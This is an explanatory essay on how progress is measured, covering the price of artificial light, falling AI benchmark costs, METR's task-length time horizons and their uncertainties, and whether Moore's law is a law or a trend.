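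The opposite error, mistaking an effect of the unit for a real singularity, is easier to make. Suppose a system answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and improves by one percentage point a year. Its average number of questions per error is 10 at the start, 20 after five years, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. These figures follow 100/(10 − t), an exact hyperbola with a finite-time singularity, but after ten years the system has simply stopped making mistakes on this kind of question. Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, after the infinity at the event horizon in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates and not from the black hole. Ord warns that AI time horizons may behave similarly.

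### The price of light

Economists usually deal with the problem by choosing one service and measuring what it costs over time. Inflation-adjusted money and the hours people must work to pay for something are both ratio scales, so "half the price" has a clear meaning.

The classic example is artificial light. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, estimated its price back to Babylonian times. The unit was the lumen-hour, the light that a source of one lumen gives in an hour (a traditional 60-watt bulb produces 860 lumens). As the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* recounts, he burned 9 kilograms of wood for three hours and recorded the firelight with a light meter, then did the same with a Roman lamp and sesame oil. Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives his figures for later technologies as well:

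| Source of light | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti (whale wax) candle | 0.10 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 |
| Early gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Filament bulb, 1990 | 14 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68 |

He estimates that people in the Stone Age worked 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, to get 1,000 lumen-hours of light, and that by 1800 the same amount took about five hours.

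A conventional price index tracks the prices of the things people buy to make light. By that method, according to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017), light became three to five times more expensive between 1800 and 1992, although it became more than a hundred times cheaper per lumen-hour. When a household replaces its candles with gas lamps, the index records changes in the price of candles and then of gas, but not the extra light that each dollar buys after the switch. Nordhaus found that traditional indexes overstate the rise in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Spread evenly over the period, this is an error of nearly 4 per cent a year.

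Even in the better unit, the history of light is not a smooth exponential. Lighting efficiency grew by an average of 3.5 per cent a year from 1800 to 1992, according to figures by Nordhaus quoted by AIER, an economic research institute. But filament bulbs improved by only 1.6 per cent a year between 1883 and 1990, and the compact fluorescent bulb that followed was almost five times as efficient. The price of light also depends on the price of energy and the cost of equipment, according to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*. Before compact fluorescents, in what Our World in Data calls a period of relative stagnation in lighting technology, light became cheaper because electricity did. Efficiency also has a maximum of 683 lumens per watt, only about ten times what the 1992 bulb gave.

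### The price of a benchmark score

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a similar calculation for AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. On average, the cost fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A score of 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

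This method avoids most of the problems with test scores because it uses them only to decide whether two models perform equally well. It therefore doesn't matter that 80 per cent is not twice as good as 40 per cent.

However, the fall in the price of any one score slows over time, so it is not exponential. Roodman and Bye find that the price falls by 66 per cent a quarter when models have just reached the score, equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32 per cent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The 13-fold average therefore depends on the mix of new and old scores it includes. It also depends on the subject, with prices falling 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

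Other researchers who asked nearly the same question got very different answers. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at 5- to 10-fold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index for the whole market in text and code models, as a statistical agency might, and found that prices fell much more slowly between January 2025 and July 2026.

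| Estimate | What stays fixed | Price falls each year by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | a score on one of six benchmarks | 9 to 900 |
| Roodman and Bye | a score on one of five benchmarks | 13 |
| *The Price of Progress* | benchmark performance | 5 to 10 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | estimated capability, across the models on sale | 1.7 |
| Zhu, without adjustment | the model itself | 1.07 |

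The last two rows come from the same price lists. A *matched-model* index follows each model's price from month to month, which companies rarely change. A *hedonic* index estimates how price rises with quality, then measures how the price of a given quality has changed. Suppose that prices double with every ten points of capability, and that a new model goes on sale at the same price as an old one that scores ten points lower. The hedonic index shows that the price of the new model's level of quality has halved, while the matched-model index shows no change.

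Zhu's figures are lower than Epoch AI's partly because the index covers all models on sale, while Epoch AI looks only for the cheapest one that reaches a given score. Zhu also measured list prices per token (a fragment of text a few letters long), which miss any savings from a model needing fewer tokens for each answer. Zhu's data could not establish any fall in the price per completed task, but most of the token counts were from a later period than the prices, so this is not strong evidence against Epoch AI's result.

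The hedonic method brings back the problem of spacing, because it depends on how many points better the new model is. Zhu estimated capability from 64 benchmarks, using ten of them as anchors to link older and newer models. Six of the ten showed signs that models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the distances between them. Depending on the statistical treatment, the quality-adjusted price fell by 40 to 59 per cent a year with all ten anchors and by 29 to 32 per cent without the six. Two capability scales can therefore rank models almost identically and still give very different rates of improvement. The decline was also uneven, with two months accounting for half of it and no fall in the index between January and July 2026.

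### What falling prices leave out

A service has no price until someone can supply it. Nobody could buy a PhD-level science answer from an AI system in 2015, so Epoch AI's price series for that level of performance begins only after the most important advance, which was making such answers possible at all. *The Price of Progress* finds that much of the improvement on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. A chart of the falling price of old abilities therefore leaves out another trend, in which new abilities arrive at a higher price.

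Falling prices also overstate what people gain, because each further unit of a service is usually worth less to them. Econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018) reports that a typical middle-class urban household spent about 4 per cent of its income on light in 1800 and less than 1 per cent in the 1990s. If light becomes ten times cheaper and the 1800 household keeps using the same amount, it saves 3.6 per cent of its income. The next tenfold fall saves it 0.36 per cent, and the one after that 0.036 per cent. Even if the price keeps falling exponentially, the household's total savings can never exceed the original 4 per cent.

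People also use more light when it is cheap. Our World in Data estimates that use per person rose 11,800-fold between 1800 and 2000. The benefit did not grow as much, because a lamp to read by matters more than the thousandth bulb in an office block. Additional use of AI presumably brings smaller benefits too, although a large fall in price could also make new uses worthwhile, such as running thousands of AI researchers at once.

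Finally, someone has to decide which technologies to track. Roodman and Bye compare AI with DNA sequencing, computing, lithium batteries and electricity, all of which became much cheaper. Their figure for electricity covers the century up to 1973, the year of the first oil crisis, after which American electricity prices rose. These comparisons are sensible for testing the claim that AI is getting cheaper faster than anything before it, since the fastest past cases are the ones that could refute it. They would be a poor sample for estimating how fast technology improves in general.

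A fairer sample would include technologies that stopped improving, as airliners did in cruising speed. Exhaust speed, which largely determines how much a rocket can lift, has risen by only about a tenth in hydrogen-fuelled engines since the early 1960s. After inflation, new nuclear plants in the United States cost several times as much per kilowatt as those started in the 1960s. Filament bulbs barely improved in their last decades.

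Whether a technology has stalled can also depend on the unit. Airliners fly no faster than the early jets did, but they burn far less fuel per passenger. Someone who searches through enough technologies and units will find as many exponentials as they want. Choosing the technologies and units before looking at the trends helps prevent this, as does weighting each technology by what people spend on it, which Nordhaus did in his study of American consumption.

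## Measuring AI progress by the length of tasks

METR measures an AI system's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the working time a skilled human needs, and hours of work have a natural zero, which most test scores lack. METR's chart of time horizons is probably the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

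### From timed people to a trend line

To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. AI systems then try the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores the results.

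For each system, METR fits a curve of success against task length:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log2 t

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and α and β are constants for that system. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which *p* is one half, and it equals 2^(α/β). METR plots this length on a logarithmic axis against the system's release date and fits a straight line to the best systems. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not force the points to follow an exponential.

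GPT-5's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for the length of task GPT-5 can complete as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures imply that halving the length of a task multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would have a one-in-five chance of completing a task of twelve and a half hours, and a 99 per cent chance of completing one of about half a minute. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short.

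A two-hour horizon refers to how long the work takes a person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The people METR times have not seen the task before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI can replace an experienced employee for two hours. METR also counts only work that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

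### The results so far

In March 2025, METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. It has revised the trend twice since then:

| Published | Systems covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 6.5 months | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7-fold |
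| January 2026 | since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | current trend | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January revision, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because METR's estimates for old systems changed. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

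On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too steep. If a system solves most of the tasks, too strong a penalty can flatten its curve and make its 50 per cent horizon too long. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The system had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, which left few tasks that could show its limits. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

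METR then tested models on new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Going from one hour to 27 in the 20 months since March 2025 would take 4.75 doublings of 4.2 months each, a little slower than the reported trend. The two horizons come from different tasks, so the difference need not be an error, but it shows the risk of combining results from two tests into one curve.

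### What the number depends on

The length of tasks that AI can complete depends heavily on the kind of task. METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a lag of 19 to 24 months. Epoch AI reports that on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people took a median of 112 seconds and succeeded about 73 per cent of the time, while the best AI systems then succeeded a little over 40 per cent of the time. The same systems could find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

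The measured horizon also depends on the success threshold, and analysts disagree about how to calculate the 80 per cent horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty. An AI might have an 80 per cent chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length, but a lower chance on a random task of that length, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the analysis estimates an 80 per cent horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for random ones. METR's own figure was about 15 minutes.

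METR's Thomas Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to every task, including hard ones, so its figure is already closer to the random-task definition. The analysis's author accepted that METR does not calculate the average-difficulty version. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that much of the apparent variation in difficulty came from poor estimates of how long tasks take people. The dispute affects forecasts less than current horizons, since by the analysis's estimate it shifts forecast dates by about a year.

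Those estimates weaken the whole method. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January 2026 set, and relied on estimates for the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29 per cent of all 228 tasks had no usable measurement. The statistician recalled hearing that, for tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Even without this problem, METR's error bars have typically been a factor of two in each direction. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

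*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published under a pseudonym on 29 November 2026, tested how much uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the results. It allowed for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried and tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

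This contrast is expected, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 moves the whole line up a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. It also moves every forecast date by only 1.2 doublings, or about four months. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data cannot rule out. If the people who did the 27-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the 27-hour horizon would be 54 hours at the slower group's speed, and the doubling time since March 2025 would be 17 per cent shorter.

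### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, while a lot of real work has neither. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for the length of tasks their models complete inside the companies. Naam estimated each model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that predicted very fast progress, gave horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

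Naam also compared the companies' figures with the estimated frontier on 1 September, a horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so their internal horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes.

Naam lists three replies: the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the estimates, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the companies' tasks may be impossible.

The index seems to exaggerate the gap at the frontier. If the ratio between 50 and 80 per cent horizons is the same as for GPT-5, an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50 per cent horizon of about 146 hours, more than five times the 27 hours that was the longest METR reported in November. By the same ratio, METR's 27 hours would imply an 80 per cent horizon of about five hours, which is still 25 times OpenAI's figure. A lead by Anthropic can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because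 they are between different estimates for the same OpenAI and Google models.

Impossible tasks could explain much more. If nobody could do 15 per cent of the tasks, perhaps because the data they need do not exist, a model would have to solve 94 per cent of the rest to succeed on 80 per cent overall. On GPT-5's success curve, this would make the 80 per cent horizon 5.5 times shorter. If 19 per cent were impossible, the horizon would be about 40 times shorter, and at 20 per cent it would be zero, however good the model. The 50 per cent horizon would fall by less than half even if 19 per cent of tasks were impossible, so comparing horizons at 50 per cent would show whether impossible tasks are the main cause.

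A constant gap of a factor of 33 would mostly mean a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current pace. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. But four months is too short to establish a slower trend, because METR's trend predicts only slightly more than one doubling in that time, and employees may hand over harder work as models improve.

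METR's results on tasks that require judgement also suggest that its main measure overstates AI's abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while models a year ago were clearly below it. The bar is apparently lower than what METR would need to use a design.

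Other tests of real work gave similar results. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. If reviewers rejected half of all passing work at every task length, and METR counted only accepted work, no system would have a 50 per cent horizon. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Two models that roughly tie on the Epoch index scored 17 points apart on this work.

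### The argument from an infinite horizon

One argument for expecting horizons to grow faster than exponentially is that an AI that could do every task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, growth must become faster than exponential before then.

The reasoning is valid, but it does not show when the change happens. Horizons could double every 3.6 months for another decade and grow much faster only in the final weeks. The reasoning also depends on people having no limit of their own. METR's contractors sometimes fail, and METR calculates task lengths only from their successes. An AI that exactly matched the contractors would fail as often as they do, so if they failed more than half of the very long tasks, its 50 per cent horizon would be finite.

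Cotra suggests that a horizon might become unbounded in practice because long projects can be divided. An hour of debugging is hard to split up, since each step depends on the last, but a team can split a month of work into parts, and nearly always does so with projects that take years. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and assign parts of a larger project to others, and together they might make progress on projects of any size.

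Cotra expects this probably won't fully work, because planning is hard too. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. If planning always takes a third as long as the project and nobody can divide the planning, a system with an 80-hour horizon can manage projects of up to 240 hours. This triples its effective horizon but doesn't change the trend's slope. If AI systems can divide the planning in the same way, there is no limit to the length of projects they can manage.

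The infinity would appear in this case because very long tasks stop getting harder. Nguyen and Fithian found something similar in a short range of METR's data when they estimated each task's difficulty for AI separately from how long it took people. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that took people 2 minutes and tasks that took 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

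Suppose that difficulty levels off completely, so that a task of *t* hours has a difficulty of 10t/(t + 10). A 10-hour task then has a difficulty of 5, a 90-hour task has a difficulty of 9, and no task reaches 10. Suppose also that an AI with ability *A* has even odds on a task of difficulty *A*, and that its odds double with each extra unit of ability. Its 50 per cent horizon is then

10A/(10 − A) hours

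If ability rises steadily by one unit a year, this formula is a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity.

| Ability | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on extremely long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 hours | 4.3 hours | 3% |
| 8 | 40 hours | 15 hours | 20% |
| 9 | 90 hours | 23 hours | 33% |
| 10 | infinite | 40 hours | 50% |
| 11 | infinite | 90 hours | 67% |
| 12 | infinite | infinite | 80% |

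When the 50 per cent horizon becomes infinite, the AI still fails half of the longest tasks and has an 80 per cent horizon of one working week. Its ability is 10, one unit higher than the year before, and the growth in its ability has not accelerated. The infinite horizon is the kind of coordinate singularity that Ord warned about.

METR's definition of a task makes an infinite horizon even harder to interpret. If AI systems could do year-long projects by splitting them into week-long parts, METR's rule about the thousand maths problems would make those projects collections of week-long tasks. METR would run out of long tasks to test, and the horizon would have no clear value. Cotra describes a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by how long a large team needs instead. A project that takes one person a year might take a team a month, so the horizon would grow more slowly at the long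 end for the same progress.

### Steady or accelerating?

None of this rules out real acceleration, but the chart of horizons is a poor instrument for detecting it. METR tried fitting a hyperbola to its data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better. With the January 2026 tasks, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested four shapes and found that all fitted about equally well. One of them was a curve that levels off, and it almost never reached a horizon of one month. The other three gave these average dates for the 50 per cent horizon:

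| Growth of the horizon | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster, with ability following a power of time | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Faster, with ability following a quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The analysis used 125 years as an example of the task horizon a forecaster might require before AI could automate programming. It also fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity, starting with a range of plausible dates for the singularity. The data hardly changed that range, so they provided almost no information about when the singularity would happen, if it happened at all. Kwa replied that including systems from before 2023 would favour an exponential or something slightly faster, but refitting with those systems did not change the overall result.

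A simple example shows how long it might take to distinguish exponential growth from faster growth. Suppose two horizons start equal and both take four months to double for the first time. One keeps doubling every four months, while each later doubling of the other takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The accelerating horizon is only 31 per cent longer after a year, 2.3 times as long after 18 months and 6.5 times as long after two years, and it becomes infinite after 40 months. If each measurement could be off by a factor of two, the curves are hard to tell apart for at least the first year and a half. Telling them apart would take longer in practice, because the starting pace is also uncertain.

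The doubling time appeared to shrink for a while. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's January 2026 estimate for systems released since 2024 was 89 days. But the November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so the latest result does not continue the decline. The tasks changed between those two estimates, so the doubling time may not have risen either. A single shift to a faster exponential around 2024 fits these numbers at least as well as continuing acceleration.

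Forecasts of further acceleration have not been accurate so far. A commenter on tdo's post read the accelerating line in *AI 2027* as predicting an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Kwa gives METR's figure as 42 minutes for what he took to be Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to over 100 hours in March, after seeing the result for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her January forecast, although harder tasks may have lowered it.

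To separate the two explanations, METR would need to test successive systems on a fixed set of long tasks with measured human times. Tracking ability as well as horizons would also help. If difficulty were flat between, say, 50 and 500 hours, the horizon would grow tenfold with almost no gain in ability, and the chart would misleadingly suggest explosive progress. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability directly and rescaled it, the results almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. The straight line on METR's chart may therefore be a better record of steadily rising ability than of the length of tasks.

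Acceleration across many kinds of work would be stronger evidence that AI is speeding up AI research than a steeper line for software alone. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and companies can use reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). A new training method could produce a faster exponential in those fields even if AI weren't speeding up AI research. A feedback loop should keep shortening the doubling time as AI takes over more of the research. Repeated measurements inside companies, like METR's assessment of Anthropic, may therefore show it earlier than the public chart.

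## Whether Moore's law is a law or a trend

People who expect a trend in AI progress to continue often cite Moore's law as a precedent. The number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on the most advanced chips has doubled roughly every two years since the early 1970s, a far longer record than any measure of AI has. How strongly this precedent supports their expectation depends on what kept the doubling going and whether anyone could have known in advance that it would last.

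### What Moore forecast

Gordon Moore was head of research at the chip-maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), the article behind Moore's law. The article was mainly concerned with cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each of them cheaper, because they share the silicon and its packaging. Past a certain number, so many chips are faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, components were cheapest at about 50 per chip. Moore reported that this number had been doubling every year and expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

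Moore drew his line through only five data points, starting with Fairchild's first planar transistor of 1959, writes Chris Mack, a specialist in chip lithography, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. In 1965, Fairchild was about to release a chip with roughly 64 components, and doubling that number every year would give 65,536 by 1975. In 1975, Intel, which Moore had co-founded, was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components. This was half the forecast but still a 500-fold increase, equivalent to doubling every 13 months.

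Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then worked out where the growth had come from. By his annual doubling rule, complexity had increased about 65,000-fold since 1959:

| Source of growth | Factor, 1959–1975 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 |
| "Cleverness" (less wasted space) | about 100 | 6.7 |

Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and the lines on them finer. But the new memory chips, called charge-coupled devices, packed their components so tightly that he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without the gains from cleverness, the table shows 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore suggested that the pace might slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short account of the forecast, also mentions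 that his newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memories.

Charge-coupled memories proved too error-prone, and Intel abandoned them. Mack notes that logic chips have still doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. Moore got the pace right even though the product that had persuaded him to revise his forecast failed, so his success is not good evidence that he understood the cause of the doubling.

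### One name for several claims

Neither paper forecast how fast computers would become. Later writers applied the name "Moore's law" to speed, performance and price as well as to the number of components:

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | components per chip at the lowest cost per component | 1 year | 1,024-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | components on the most complex chips | 2 years | 32-fold |
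| Popular version | computing speed or performance | 18 months | 102-fold |
| Price version | transistors or computing power per dollar | varies | varies |

Even Moore's own two versions measure different things, because the most complex chip a company can sell need not have the cheapest components. His 1975 chart also has no chips from between 1965 and 1968 because, he later explained, it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the limit of what manufacturers could make. Leaving that gap is reasonable in a chart of the limit, but readers who thought the chart showed typical chips saw progress as smoother than it was.

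Each precise version of Moore's law is easy to refute. Annual doubling ended in the 1970s, and the version about speed failed around 2005, when processor clock speeds stopped rising much beyond 4 billion cycles per second. But anyone who can choose the quantity and the doubling time afterwards will nearly always find a version that fits. Mack divides the history into "Moore's Law 1.0", in which chips gained components, and "2.0", in which components became smaller and cheaper. He expected a "3.0" that would combine sensors and other functions on one chip. He conceded that it would have no regular road map, and because it specifies no quantity or date, no result could count against it.

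### Popper's distinction

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he thought this belief confused laws with trends. A scientific law is universal and conditional, meaning that a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold. A trend is a fact about a particular stretch of history. Popper gave technical progress as an example of a trend that people had mistaken for a law.

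Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, which reprints long passages from Popper's book, includes his example of a thread that breaks. He explains the break with a law, that any thread of this kind breaks under more than one pound, and a fact about the occasion, that someone hung two pounds on it. A trend can be explained in the same way, but it lasts only as long as the facts on which it depends. Popper therefore recommended repeatedly trying to imagine conditions under which the trend would disappear. He thought that believers in historical laws failed to do this, and he called their supposed laws "absolute trends".

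Moore's law is a trend rather than a law because it depends on companies paying to develop each new generation of chips. They would stop if nobody wanted faster computers, or if a new chip factory cost more than its chips could earn.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because we can't know today what we shall know only tomorrow. This argument does not show that forecasts like Moore's fail, because Moore predicted how many components a chip would hold, not which inventions would make this possible. A forecaster can expect engineers to find some way of making transistors smaller without knowing what it will be. Popper accepted that observing trends can be useful in practice.

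### Physics and money

One part of the explanation does contain a law in Popper's sense. In the 1970s, the IBM engineer Robert Dennard worked out what happens when every dimension of a transistor shrinks by the same proportion and the voltage falls with it. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

If its dimensions shrink to 70 per cent, its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) also falls to 70 per cent, and it can switch about 1.4 times as often. The result depends on the voltage:

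| After shrinking to 70% | Voltage also falls to 70% | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 times | 2 times |
| Switching speed | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Power per transistor | half | the same |
| Heat per unit of area | the same | 2 times |

As the voltage fell, each generation of chips was denser and faster without running hotter. Mack writes that this ended in the early 2000s, when transistors became smaller than about 100 nanometres. Electrons leaked through them even when they were switched off, and engineers had to stop lowering the voltage so sharply. The rule no longer applied because the voltage wasn't falling fast enough to meet its condition. Chip-makers could still double the number of transistors, but they could no longer also raise the speed without overheating the chip.

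Physics explains why smaller transistors were so valuable for thirty years, but not why companies doubled the number on a chip every two years rather than every four. The pace also depended on spending, and the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

That spending was worthwhile because chips became cheaper to use while costing about the same to make. According to Mack, chip-makers kept the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon nearly constant for decades. The share of working chips rose from about 20 per cent in the 1970s to between 80 and 90 per cent, silicon wafers became larger, and lithography tools became 100 times as expensive but 100 times as fast. If the cost per area is constant, doubling the density of transistors halves the cost of each one. Over fifty years, the cost of a transistor fell from $30 in 2015 money to about a billionth of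 a dollar, halving every 17 months.

By 2015, this arrangement was weakening. Mack reports that the cost per area had been rising by about 10 per cent a year, while the area of a transistor had been shrinking by about 25 per cent. The cost per transistor therefore still fell by about 17 per cent a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). But if transistors shrank by only 9 per cent a year, the same rise in cost per area would cancel the saving.

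A leading-edge factory now costs more than $20 billion. The number of companies able to make the most advanced chips has fallen from more than twenty in the early 2000s to three: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Progress can continue as long as sales grow with costs, but rising costs make it depend on a few companies and on markets large enough to pay for the next factory.

### A forecast that helps to fulfil itself

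Historians have suggested that the forecast helped keep the industry on schedule. David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress, "legislated" by the industry's leading institutions because it was useful. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains why they needed such a forecast. Making a chip takes many steps that depend on one another, and different companies supply the tools and materials for each. Chip-makers also left much of their long-range research to suppliers, universities and governments. Because none of these organisations could see all the others' plans, they needed a shared document, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, with dates they could all aim for.

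Suppose everyone expects the next generation of chips in two years. A supplier that takes three years loses its customers, while one that finishes in a year has paid extra for a tool nobody can use yet. Each supplier does best by being ready in two years, so the forecast comes true because people believe it. Mody says even the heads of chip companies are largely locked into the schedule, because they think their partners and competitors are.

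This account explains why companies moved in step but not their pace, since the same reasoning would work if everyone expected the next generation in three years. It also can't explain the early decades. The American industry published its first national roadmap in the 1990s, about thirty years after the doubling began, and Moore doubted that anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast.

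Competition seems a better explanation for why the trend held in the early 1980s. American companies delayed their 64-kilobit memory chips by trying new techniques they hoped to use in the following generation. Japanese companies improved their existing designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. Without the Japanese companies, buyers would have had to wait, and the trend would have slowed.

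A shared target cannot overcome every technical difficulty. According to Mack, the industry expected to introduce extreme ultraviolet lithography as early as 2004. Chip-makers did not use it for mass production until 2019. In the meantime, they kept shrinking transistors by printing the finest patterns in several passes, which cost more.

Products without a famous forecast also become cheaper exponentially. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies. The cost of polyester fibre, for example, fell by about 11 per cent a year. An exponential trend therefore does not require a self-fulfilling forecast. Moore's law may still have helped chips sustain an unusually fast trend after the 1990s, by reducing the risk that a tool would arrive before the rest of the factory was ready for it.

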